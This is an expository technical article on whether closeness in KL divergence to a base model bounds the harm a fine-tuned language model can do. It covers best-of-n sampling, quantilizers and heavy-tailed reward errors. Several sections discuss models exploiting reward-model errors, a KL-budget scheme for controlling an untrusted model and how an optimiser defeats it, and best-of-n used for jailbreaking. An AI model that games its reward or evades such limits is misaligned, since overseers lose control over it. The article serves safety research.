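# Formal guarantees and empirical evidence for the safety of fine-tuned language models

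## Fine-tuning, KL divergence and the two kinds of evidence

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after a given stretch of text, and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or solves problems. The model from which fine-tuning starts is the base model, also called the reference model or reference policy. In many fine-tuning runs, the base model has already gone through several rounds of training.

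Fine-tuning changes a model's output probabilities and therefore what it writes, so tests of the base model may not all still apply. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which many developers penalize during training to keep it small. When it is small, people may infer that the fine-tuned model is acceptable because it is close to a base model they know and accept. Whether that inference is sound depends on what KL divergence measures and what has been proved about it.

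### Training against a reward

In the simplest form of fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains the model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with its model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair of answers the training loss was −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, so the difference between two answers' scores estimates the log-odds that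 a person would prefer one to the other. In the last step the imitation-trained model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm shifted probability towards the answers that scored well. At each token the team subtracted a penalty for departing from the imitation-trained model, which was the base model for this step.

The penalty exists because the learned score is a proxy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if training maximises that score alone, the model may exploit the reward model's errors. Ouyang and colleagues gave the same reason. Three years earlier, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had named three purposes for the penalty, none of which was to limit harm. The penalty kept the output varied, kept the model within the range where the reward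 model's scores were still valid, and kept the text coherent and on topic, which mattered because the labellers judged only style. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that π writes, r the reward, π₀ the base model and β a positive number that sets the price of divergence. The best possible π has a simple form:

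π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The second formula multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to one. Solving it for r and substituting the result into the first formula gives J = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π⋆.

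In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, which revises a prior belief using evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π⋆ is the posterior. A larger β weakens the evidence and keeps π⋆ closer to the base model. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents, replacing the single answer with a sequence of states.

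The Bayesian reading of the penalty is mathematically sound, but it doesn't guarantee a good result, because any faults in the prior (the base model) or the evidence (the reward) carry over to the posterior. An answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, but fine-tuning can make an occasional behaviour common if it earns a high reward. Korbak and colleagues themselves cite as a limitation of RLHF that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which a model can find and exploit during training.

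Actual training only approximates this optimum, and the explicit penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a chosen threshold. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, but *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course points to recent recipes for training agents that omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Developers can still measure the KL of such models after training, so they can still make the argument from closeness.

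### What the number measures

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is computed from answers written by the fine-tuned model. Each answer has a density ratio, which is how many times more likely the answer is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty coefficient β during training to reach 6 nats on one writing task and 10 on another. Ten nats correspond to a typical density ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for continuations of at most 24 tokens.

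KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The average runs over text from the fine-tuned model, so KL grows quickly when that model writes things the base model would hardly ever write, but rises only slightly when it stops writing things the base model sometimes writes. Suppose a base model adds a safety warning to 5% of its answers to some prompt and the fine-tuned model never does. If nothing else changes, the KL is about 0.05 nats. With the models in the opposite order, it is infinite. Because of this asymmetry, KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.

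A reader also needs to know whether a reported KL figure is for a whole answer or per token and, if it is per token, how long the answers were. The total KL is the sum of the contributions of all the tokens, and the per-token KL is that sum divided by the length. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on VibeThinker-3B, a small open model for mathematical reasoning. The logged per-token KL stayed below about 0.0019, but the answers averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so the total could have reached about 1.5 nats. That is enough to raise the frequency of a behaviour from 1% of answers to nearly half, though the paper's tests found no such rise in unsafe answers.

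Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for modern language models, because the sum runs over infinitely many possible texts. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual way to estimate them, which is to sample answers from the fine-tuned model, score each one under both models, and average the differences in log-probability. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative. They compared a small model that writes film reviews with a version fine-tuned to write favourable ones, and found a KL of 6.76 averaged over 512 prompts. A popular alternative estimator that is never negative gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54, against 0.16 for the plain method. It did worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the samples occasionally included a hostile review that was likely under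 the base model but that the fine-tuned model almost never wrote, and one such review could dominate the average.

The choice of estimator affects training as well as reporting. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four common ways of coding the penalty and found that only one pushes the model, on average, in the direction given by the objective J. In another, the penalty's average push is exactly zero, so it only adds noise. Reporting that a model was trained with a KL penalty is therefore a weaker claim than reporting that its KL was measured and found to be small.

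### A worked example

Suppose that a base model answers a certain prompt harmfully 1% of the time, and that the reward model, through some error, scores harmful answers higher than harmless ones by 2β. Suppose also that the score depends on nothing else. At the optimum each harmful answer gains a factor of e², or about 7.39, relative to the harmless ones. The new rate of harm is

0.01 × 7.39 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 7.39) ≈ 0.069

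The fine-tuned model now gives a harmful answer 6.9% of the time, almost seven times as often as before. The total KL is

0.069 × ln(0.069 / 0.01) + 0.931 × ln(0.931 / 0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats

Averaged over a 500-token answer, this is less than 0.0002 nats per token, which would be hard to tell from zero on a chart of a training run.

The example also does not need a large error in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on the base model's text had a standard deviation of 1, and they set β to 0.1 for one summarisation task, which makes 2β a fifth of a standard deviation. If training reached the optimum, an error of one standard deviation would raise the share of harmful answers from 1% to more than 99%, with a total KL of about 4.6 nats. The same team aimed for more than that, 6 and 10 nats, in its writing tasks.

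The same arithmetic can also be reassuring. If someone has shown that the base model gives harmful answers at most 1% of the time on these prompts, and that the total KL on them is at most 0.08 nats, then the new rate cannot be much above 7%. Whether 7% is tolerable depends on the harm, but the bound itself follows mathematically from the KL and the base rate together.

### Guarantees and evidence

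A formal guarantee is a theorem that bounds harm, given stated assumptions about the model, the inputs and the harm. Empirical evidence is the model's observed behaviour in tests, trials or use, from which people infer how it will behave elsewhere. A measured KL divergence is empirical evidence, because it is estimated from samples on chosen prompts. It can serve as a premise in a guarantee only if a theorem connects it to harm.

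The VibeThinker experiment measured both safety and KL divergence. Latif and colleagues gave the model 200 prompts, most of them deliberately harmful requests, and collected eight answers to each. An automated judge marked 15.44% of the answers unsafe before the KL-penalised training and 15.25% after it, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.9 to +1.6 percentage points. This is fair evidence that the training neither helped nor hurt safety much on prompts of that kind, but the model may have changed in other ways. On 200 mathematics problems, the retrained model left 49 without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the original and the two other retrained versions, even though the logged KL had remained tiny throughout.

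A bound on the total KL limits how much the rate of a given behaviour can change, but only on the mix of prompts that the bound covers. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety instruction in front of every request and tested without it, and they state that the small KL from training therefore does not bound the change in ordinary chat. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which also uses KL to analyse a different safety-training method, similarly warns that its analysis does not establish that preserved behaviour transfers to a different distribution of prompts.

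Even on the right mix of prompts, an average can hide large changes on a few of them. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves an elementary version of this for a related measure of safety loss, showing that a model can satisfy a limit on average degradation and still get worse on a nontrivial share of safety prompts. The same holds for KL. If a fine-tuned model matches its base on 999 of every 1,000 prompts, but on the remaining one the probability of a harmful answer rises from 1% to 100%, the average KL over all the prompts is still less than 0.005 nats.

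The base model must itself be safe, and often nobody has shown that it is. In an audit of the open model family OLMo 3, Latif and colleagues' judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers to one set of harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 3.9% after instruction training. In this case, the model became safer by moving away from the base model's behaviour. The same paper derives a bound on how much the unsafe rate can change when training changes a model's weights only slightly. Latif and colleagues decline to call this result a safety certificate because it limits improvement as much as deterioration.

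Ziegler and colleagues report that a coding error at OpenAI once reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. This trained the model towards text that people rated very badly while still holding it close to natural language. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". The KL penalty still kept the sentences fluent, as it was meant to.

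To derive low harm from small KL, a developer needs a bound on how often the base model does harm, a bound on the total KL over the prompts that users will actually send, and an inequality that joins the two. A developer who offers only the KL figure is relying on the expectation that similar models behave similarly. That expectation may have a good record, but then it is an empirical claim and needs its own tests. The question is whether a small KL is an argument for safety without the derivation.

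## Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers: when closeness to the base model bounds harm

Two inequalities from information theory give upper bounds on the fine-tuned model's rate of harm, q, based on the base model's rate, p, and the KL divergence between the models. Both hold for any pair of models, but the bounds are high when harm is rare. Best-of-n sampling and quantilization, two ways of choosing among a base model's outputs, have much lower bounds because they limit the density ratio of every output, while a KL limit restricts only the average of the ratio's logarithm.

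### From a KL figure to a ceiling on harm

Pinsker's inequality is the simpler of the two. For any event, the probabilities under the two models differ by at most the square root of half the KL:

|q − p| ≤ √(KL / 2)

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses it to support a training method for companies that let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. A guardrail model, which is a classifier that judges whether text is safe, scores each training example every few words. Where the text looks safe, the model learns to imitate it. Where it looks unsafe, a KL penalty pulls the model back towards the base. The theorem behind the method is

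harm(fine-tuned) ≤ harm(base) + √(2 · KL) + δ

Here KL is the total divergence averaged over prompts, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing harmful text. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and averages the results, which gives √(KL/2). The paper then doubles this term for tidiness.

The theorem depends less on the method than it appears to. A lemma in the paper's appendix bounds all harm by the first two terms alone, so δ only loosens the result, and the lemma holds for any fine-tuned model with the same KL, however it was trained. The team also tries to bound the KL by the training loss, but that loss measures divergence on the customer's text, while the theorem requires the divergence on text that the fine-tuned model writes. The tests support the method better. When the team trained a small Llama model on only harmful examples, the share of safe answers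 to one set of harmful requests fell from 90.2% to 3.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 89.4% with the new method.

The bound from Pinsker's inequality doesn't depend on how likely an event was under the base model. At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, it allows the event's probability to rise by up to 22 percentage points, whether the base rate is 30% or one in a million. At 2 nats or more, it allows any change.

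A tighter bound follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing two distributions in the same way can never increase the KL between them. Sorting answers into harmful and harmless is one kind of processing. It leaves two distributions with two outcomes each, and their KL cannot exceed the original:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

The earlier example used this inequality to limit the new rate to about 7%, given a base rate of 1% and a KL of 0.08 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 21%. Because the left-hand side is convex, the bound also holds when p, q and the KL are all averages over the same mix of prompts.

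| Total KL | Ceiling from Pinsker, p = one in a million | Tighter ceiling, p = one in a million | Tighter ceiling, p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 22% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1.84 nats | 96% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

The tighter bound is much better at 0.1 nats, but it still lets a one-in-a-million event become about 12,000 times more likely. At 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues aimed for on one of their writing tasks, it allows the event in three out of four answers. Making the event a thousand times rarer under the base model only lowers that to about half, because q can be roughly as large as the KL divided by ln(1/p), and ln(1/p) grows slowly as p shrinks.

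These ceilings are the lowest possible without further assumptions, because some model always reaches them. That model multiplies the base model's probability of each harmful answer by q/p and of each harmless answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p), and its KL equals the left-hand side of the inequality. The fine-tuned model in the earlier worked example was of this kind.

A bound on KL divergence alone can keep an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model below one in 100,000 after fine-tuning only if the total KL divergence stays under about 0.000014 nats. Estimating such a small divergence by sampling is impractical. In the worst case, it comes entirely from harmful answers, and a tester would have to draw about 100,000 answers from the fine-tuned model to expect even one.

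The inequality also gives a lower bound on divergence from observed harm. In the Llama experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers from 9.8% to 96.7%. Setting aside sampling error, the fine-tuned model must have diverged from the base model by at least 2.1 nats on those prompts. Over a 500-token answer, this minimum averages only about 0.004 nats per token.

### A KL budget and an optimiser that spends it

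*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a safety mechanism based on the data-processing inequality. A powerful model of unknown safety runs alongside a weaker, trusted one, such as GPT-4. At each step the system mixes the two models' output probabilities, giving the powerful model as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture's KL divergence from the trusted model within a set limit. The powerful model can affect the world only through the output, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the futures that follow from the mixture and from the trusted model is no larger than the divergence between their outputs. The operators therefore do not have to list the possible harms in advance. Once the limit is reached, the system continues as the trusted model would.

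The argument is valid, but the author concedes that its bounds on catastrophe are "very weak". The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to the allowed KL divergence and shrinks only slowly as the trusted model gets safer, so precautions that suffice against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats in total over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%.

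Critics object that a KL budget works against random deviation but not against an optimiser. Suppose fine-tuning uses 0.1 nats on changes unrelated to harm, such as a preference for shorter sentences. A harmful act that the base model commits once in a million answers then stays at about that rate. An optimiser that benefits from the harmful act can use the same 0.1 nats on that act alone and raise its rate to 1.2%. Dangerous behaviour may be a very small part of what a model does, so there may be an unsafe model well within the budget of a safe one. A comment under the post gives an extreme case. Even if the safe model would stab someone only once in a trillion times, the penalty for doing it is just the logarithm of a trillion, or about 28 nats.

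How much this objection matters for ordinary fine-tuning depends on the reward. Developers do not reward catastrophes on purpose, and if the errors in the reward are unrelated to harm, most of the divergence will come from harmless changes. But because training optimises the reward, scoring a few harmful answers too high is enough to concentrate the divergence on those answers. The KL figure is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell them apart.

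The same commenter suggests letting the unknown model choose only among the safe model's most likely actions, which together make up 98% of its probability. The commenter argues that if the safe model never gives a lethal action more than a 1% chance, the unknown model can never take one. This works when the safe model has a few likely actions and the lethal one falls outside the 98%. It fails when the probability is spread over many actions. If a model has 1,000 equally likely actions, 980 of them are allowed, and a lethal one may well be among them. Applying the restriction to single tokens is no safer, because a harmful text can consist entirely of common words. A rule that reliably bounds harm must limit how much more likely any complete output can become than it is under the safe model.

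### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the base model's weights. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. If each draw is independently harmful with probability p, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. This bound holds however bad the reward model is, even if it always gives the most harmful answer the highest score.

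The same limit holds for each individual answer. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns an answer y, assuming that no two answers tie. If F is the probability that a base-model draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. The base model writes y with probability F − F⁻. Since F and F⁻ lie between zero and one, Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ is at most n times F − F⁻, so the density ratio is at most n.

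Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model. Many earlier papers had used it as the exact value. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output and the KL approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where the model rarely writes the same answer twice, the formula is nearly exact.

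For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Best-of-16 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 16 in a million. If we knew only that a model's KL was at most 1.84 nats, that probability could be as high as about 17%. For n = 1,000, the KL is at most 5.9 nats and the event's probability is at most one in a thousand, whereas an arbitrary model with the same KL could give the event a probability of up to 48%.

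The protection depends on n being small compared with 1/p. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n to jailbreak models, or get them to answer requests they should refuse. An attacker draws many answers and keeps the most harmful. If the base model complies once in a thousand tries, 1,000 draws succeed 63% of the time, so the bound is still correct but offers no reassurance.

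### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, and ranks them by the agent's utility function. The agent then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. (The designer chooses this q, which is different from the probability q in the inequalities above.) An agent told to win money on the stock market would pick one of the better human strategies and would be unlikely to find one that crashes the market.

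The expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution, provided that harm is never negative. Sampling from the top 10% of actions therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the probability multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so expected harm cannot grow by more than that factor. The designer does not need to know how harmful each action is for the bound to hold.

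The converse also holds: guaranteeing this bound requires limiting the density ratio. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, and only that action is costly, the expected cost rises by more than a factor of 1/q. A rule that keeps the increase within 1/q for every possible cost function must therefore keep every density ratio within 1/q. Taylor's optimality result is that a quantilizer maximises expected utility under this restriction, because it raises the probability of the highest-ranked actions by the full factor of 1/q. The restriction also answers the objection about optimisers, since even an adversary who knows the true costs and ranks the actions to do as much damage as possible cannot raise the expected cost by more than that factor.

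A quantilizer's KL from its base distribution is ln(1/q), because every action it can take is 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. We can therefore compare the methods at equal KL. The win rate in this table is the chance that the chosen answer outscores a fresh answer from the base model, assuming many possible answers and no ties.

| Method | KL from the base | Win rate | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event |
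|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 16% | 1.84 nats | 92% | 6.3 in a million |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 94% | 16 in a million |
| Quantilizer, top sixteenth | 2.77 nats | 97% | 16 in a million |
| Any model with KL up to 1.84 nats | 1.84 nats | varies | about 165,000 in a million |

Best-of-16 and the top-sixteenth quantilizer have the same ceiling on harm, but the quantilizer wins more often and has a higher KL. Judged by KL alone, the quantilizer would seem riskier, even though its worst case is no worse. A quantilizer with the same KL as best-of-16 has a lower ceiling on harm and wins slightly less often.

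Language models make quantilizers fairly easy to approximate. In the comments on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, one reader describes sampling from a model that people already consider safe to estimate the score at the chosen percentile, then sampling again until an answer exceeds that score. The reader adds that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. Another commenter expects that a quantilizer built on a language model would perform too poorly to be useful in practice. Its performance is limited by what the base model already writes reasonably often. If a task needs an answer that the base model writes once in a billion tries, a top-1% quantilizer will write it at most once in ten million.

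### Where the ratio limits run out

The factor n or 1/q applies to each choice. If one bad choice is enough to cause harm, the risks of successive choices add up. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per base-model sample then has at most a 1,600-in-a-million chance of occurring in 100 uses of best-of-16. But some harms require a particular combination of choices, and then the factors multiply. Beirami and colleagues extend their KL bound to a blockwise version of best-of-n, which picks the best of n continuations every few tokens and achieves similar results with an n about ten times smaller. With n = 4 and ten blocks, the density ratio of the whole answer can reach 4¹⁰, or just over a million, so the bound on this ratio no longer protects against a one-in-a-million event.

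MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a trading program might decide each minute whether to buy or sell one share, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Quantilizing each decision separately can make no single decision more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. Over a million minutes, however, the program's trades could encode any million-bit computer program, which another machine might record and run. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence would restore the original guarantee, but sampling and ranking complete plans is far harder than ranking single steps.

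The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. MIRI identifies a second weakness that arises when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. The base distribution then has a high expected cost, which people accept only because the expected benefits are equally high. A quantilizer may multiply the costs by 1/q without keeping the benefits. KL-penalised training similarly depends on its base model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that if the base model is biased strongly enough against the answer people prefer, the KL-penalised optimum is biased against it too.

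Ratio limits have one practical advantage over KL limits here, in that they can be chained. If a base model is never more than 10 times as likely as some trusted model to write any given answer, then best-of-16 sampling from the base model is at most 160 times as likely as the trusted model to write it. KL limits cannot be chained this way, because KL does not obey the triangle inequality.

### Errors in the reward

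The density ratio also limits how far a model can exploit errors in the proxy reward. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the new model's answers is at most ε times the root-mean-square density ratio on the base model's answers. For best-of-n, that ratio is at most √n, so the average error on best-of-16 answers is at most 4ε.

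A small KL gives no such protection. The model in the earlier example has a KL of 0.1 nats, yet it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1.2%. That is a factor of about 12,000, or 750 times the maximum for best-of-16, although the model's KL is about one eighteenth as large.

The √n loss can actually occur. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n loses at least about 0.17 · ε · √n of true reward compared with a better policy, so drawing more samples eventually makes the answers worse. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the usual success measure, the win rate judged by the flawed reward model, would not show this, because it keeps climbing towards 100% while the loss in true reward grows. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the average error in the chosen answer grows without bound as n increases. In the paper's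 own variant, which selects less greedily to protect private data, the average error levels off, but the win rate never reaches 100%.

Recent work carries this analysis over to fine-tuned models. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the score that a developer measures for an RLHF-trained model and the score it would get with the true reward on all prompts. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The gap has three parts:

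- a sampling error, which shrinks as the developer tests more prompts and more answers per prompt;
- a reward error, equal to the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training data, multiplied by the root-mean-square density ratio between the fine-tuned model's output and that data;
- a clipping error, which arises because many training programs cut off extreme log-ratios at some threshold τ to keep the KL estimate stable.

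The second part is the Cauchy–Schwarz factor again, so a bound written for KL-regularised training also needs a limit on the density ratio. Tang and colleagues must assume that this ratio is finite on average, which a KL penalty does not ensure. They also show that part of the factor can come from the prompts. If users ask about things that were rare in the reward model's training data, the reward model's errors grow even when the language model's behaviour on each prompt has hardly changed.

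The third part does not shrink with more data, because clipping changes the quantity the developer measures by capping the log-ratios where the two models differ most. In the example with a KL of 0.1 nats, the harmful answers have a log-ratio of about 9.4. A threshold of 5 would cut each of these to 5 and lower the measured KL to about 0.05 nats, half the true value. Tang and colleagues recommend raising the threshold as the number of test samples grows, so that clipping affects a smaller share of answers.

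These bounds apply to an average score and are far too coarse for rare harms. If a developer tests 10,000 prompts with one answer each and wants 95% confidence, with β = 0.1 and τ = 10, the sampling error alone may be as large as 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A catastrophe in one answer out of a million changes the average reward by at most 0.000001. The result adds to the case for a fine-tuned model by identifying three things the developer would have to know, none of which the KL figure provides: the reward model's error, the density ratio and the effect of clipping.

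*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It bounds how much worse the result is when a developer trains against a substitute for the true reward instead of the true reward. The gap is at most a constant times the variance of the difference between the two rewards, multiplied by the largest density ratio that occurs as one reward gradually turns into the other. The variance and the ratio are both calculated relative to the distribution of answers on which the developer compares the rewards, so a developer can improve the guarantee by sampling more widely before training.

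### Carrying the limit over to a fine-tuned model

The guarantees for best-of-n and quantilizers hold only while the system keeps using those sampling methods. Drawing 16 answers to deliver one takes a lot of compute, so developers often fine-tune a new model to imitate the selected answers. Meta used best-of-n this way for Llama 2, according to Beirami and colleagues. The new model may come very close to best-of-n in KL, but nothing in the training keeps the density ratio of every answer below n. For a rare harm, the ceiling of 16 in a million no longer applies, and the developer has to rely on the weaker KL bound or on testing.

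KL-penalised training can also limit the density ratio if the reward is bounded. At the optimum, each answer's base probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no density ratio can exceed exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, and a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 2.2%. With β = 0.5, it is only 7.4, which is comparable to a mild quantilizer. This limit requires no knowledge of which answers are harmful, but it assumes that training reaches the optimum. It also disappears if the reward has no upper limit, as is the case for many reward models, and heavy-tailed errors in the scores can then make even the average true reward a poor guide to what training has achieved.

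## Heavy-tailed reward errors: high reward at almost no KL cost

Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep the model's outputs within the range that the reward model scores accurately. How well this works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a fine-tuned model can get an enormous average reward with a KL divergence from the base model close to zero, without being any more useful than the base model.

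### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimised too hard against an imperfect reward. Human labels cost too much at the scale they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

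The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·ln d)

Here a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline less severe.

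Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL was not a useful common scale for comparing the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

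Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain required many times more data. They also proved that if the rewards of the possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no model with a KL of at most K can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). At a KL of 0.00015 nats, that is 0.017 standard deviations. The same argument limits any proxy score that follows a bell curve under the base model, so for such scores a tiny KL implies a tiny gain.

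### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this ceiling disappears when the reward has a heavy tail. They write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k. A power law in which that chance is 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

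Their first theorem starts from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However high a mean and however small a KL divergence one asks for, some other distribution achieves both. To construct it, pick a large threshold t and raise the total probability of all values above t to c/t, for some constant c. Multiply each of those values' probabilities by the same factor, and scale the rest down slightly to compensate. Since every value above t is worth more than t, the change adds at least about c/t × t = c to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

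(c/t) · ln(1 / P(reward > t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t. As t increases, the KL divergence therefore approaches zero while the gain stays at least c, and c can be arbitrarily large.

Take a reward that is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its mean is 2. It exceeds one million with probability 10⁻¹², and its average when it does so is two million. Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds about 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20 to the mean. The KL is

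10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × ln(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00015 nats

A reward that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 could rise by only 0.017 at the same KL. Moving the threshold further out makes the gain of 20 cheaper still:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it under the base model | Chance after the change | Rise in mean reward | KL | Density ratio above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
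| One thousand | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 20 | 0.082 nats | 10⁴ |
| One million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 nats | 10⁷ |
| One billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0.00000022 nats | 10¹⁰ |

The theorem so far concerns distributions of numbers, but a language model produces text. Kwa and colleagues extend it to language models by using the facts that, in RLHF, each token extends the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the base model's probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on whether its reward exceeds t. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the two distributions of texts equals the KL between the two distributions of rewards. The new model's next-token probabilities are the conditional probabilities under the new distribution of texts, so it generates each complete text with the probability that distribution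 assigns.

The earlier formula for the best KL-penalised model also fails here. It divides by Z(x), the base model's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for every β when the reward is heavy-tailed, so the objective has no maximum.

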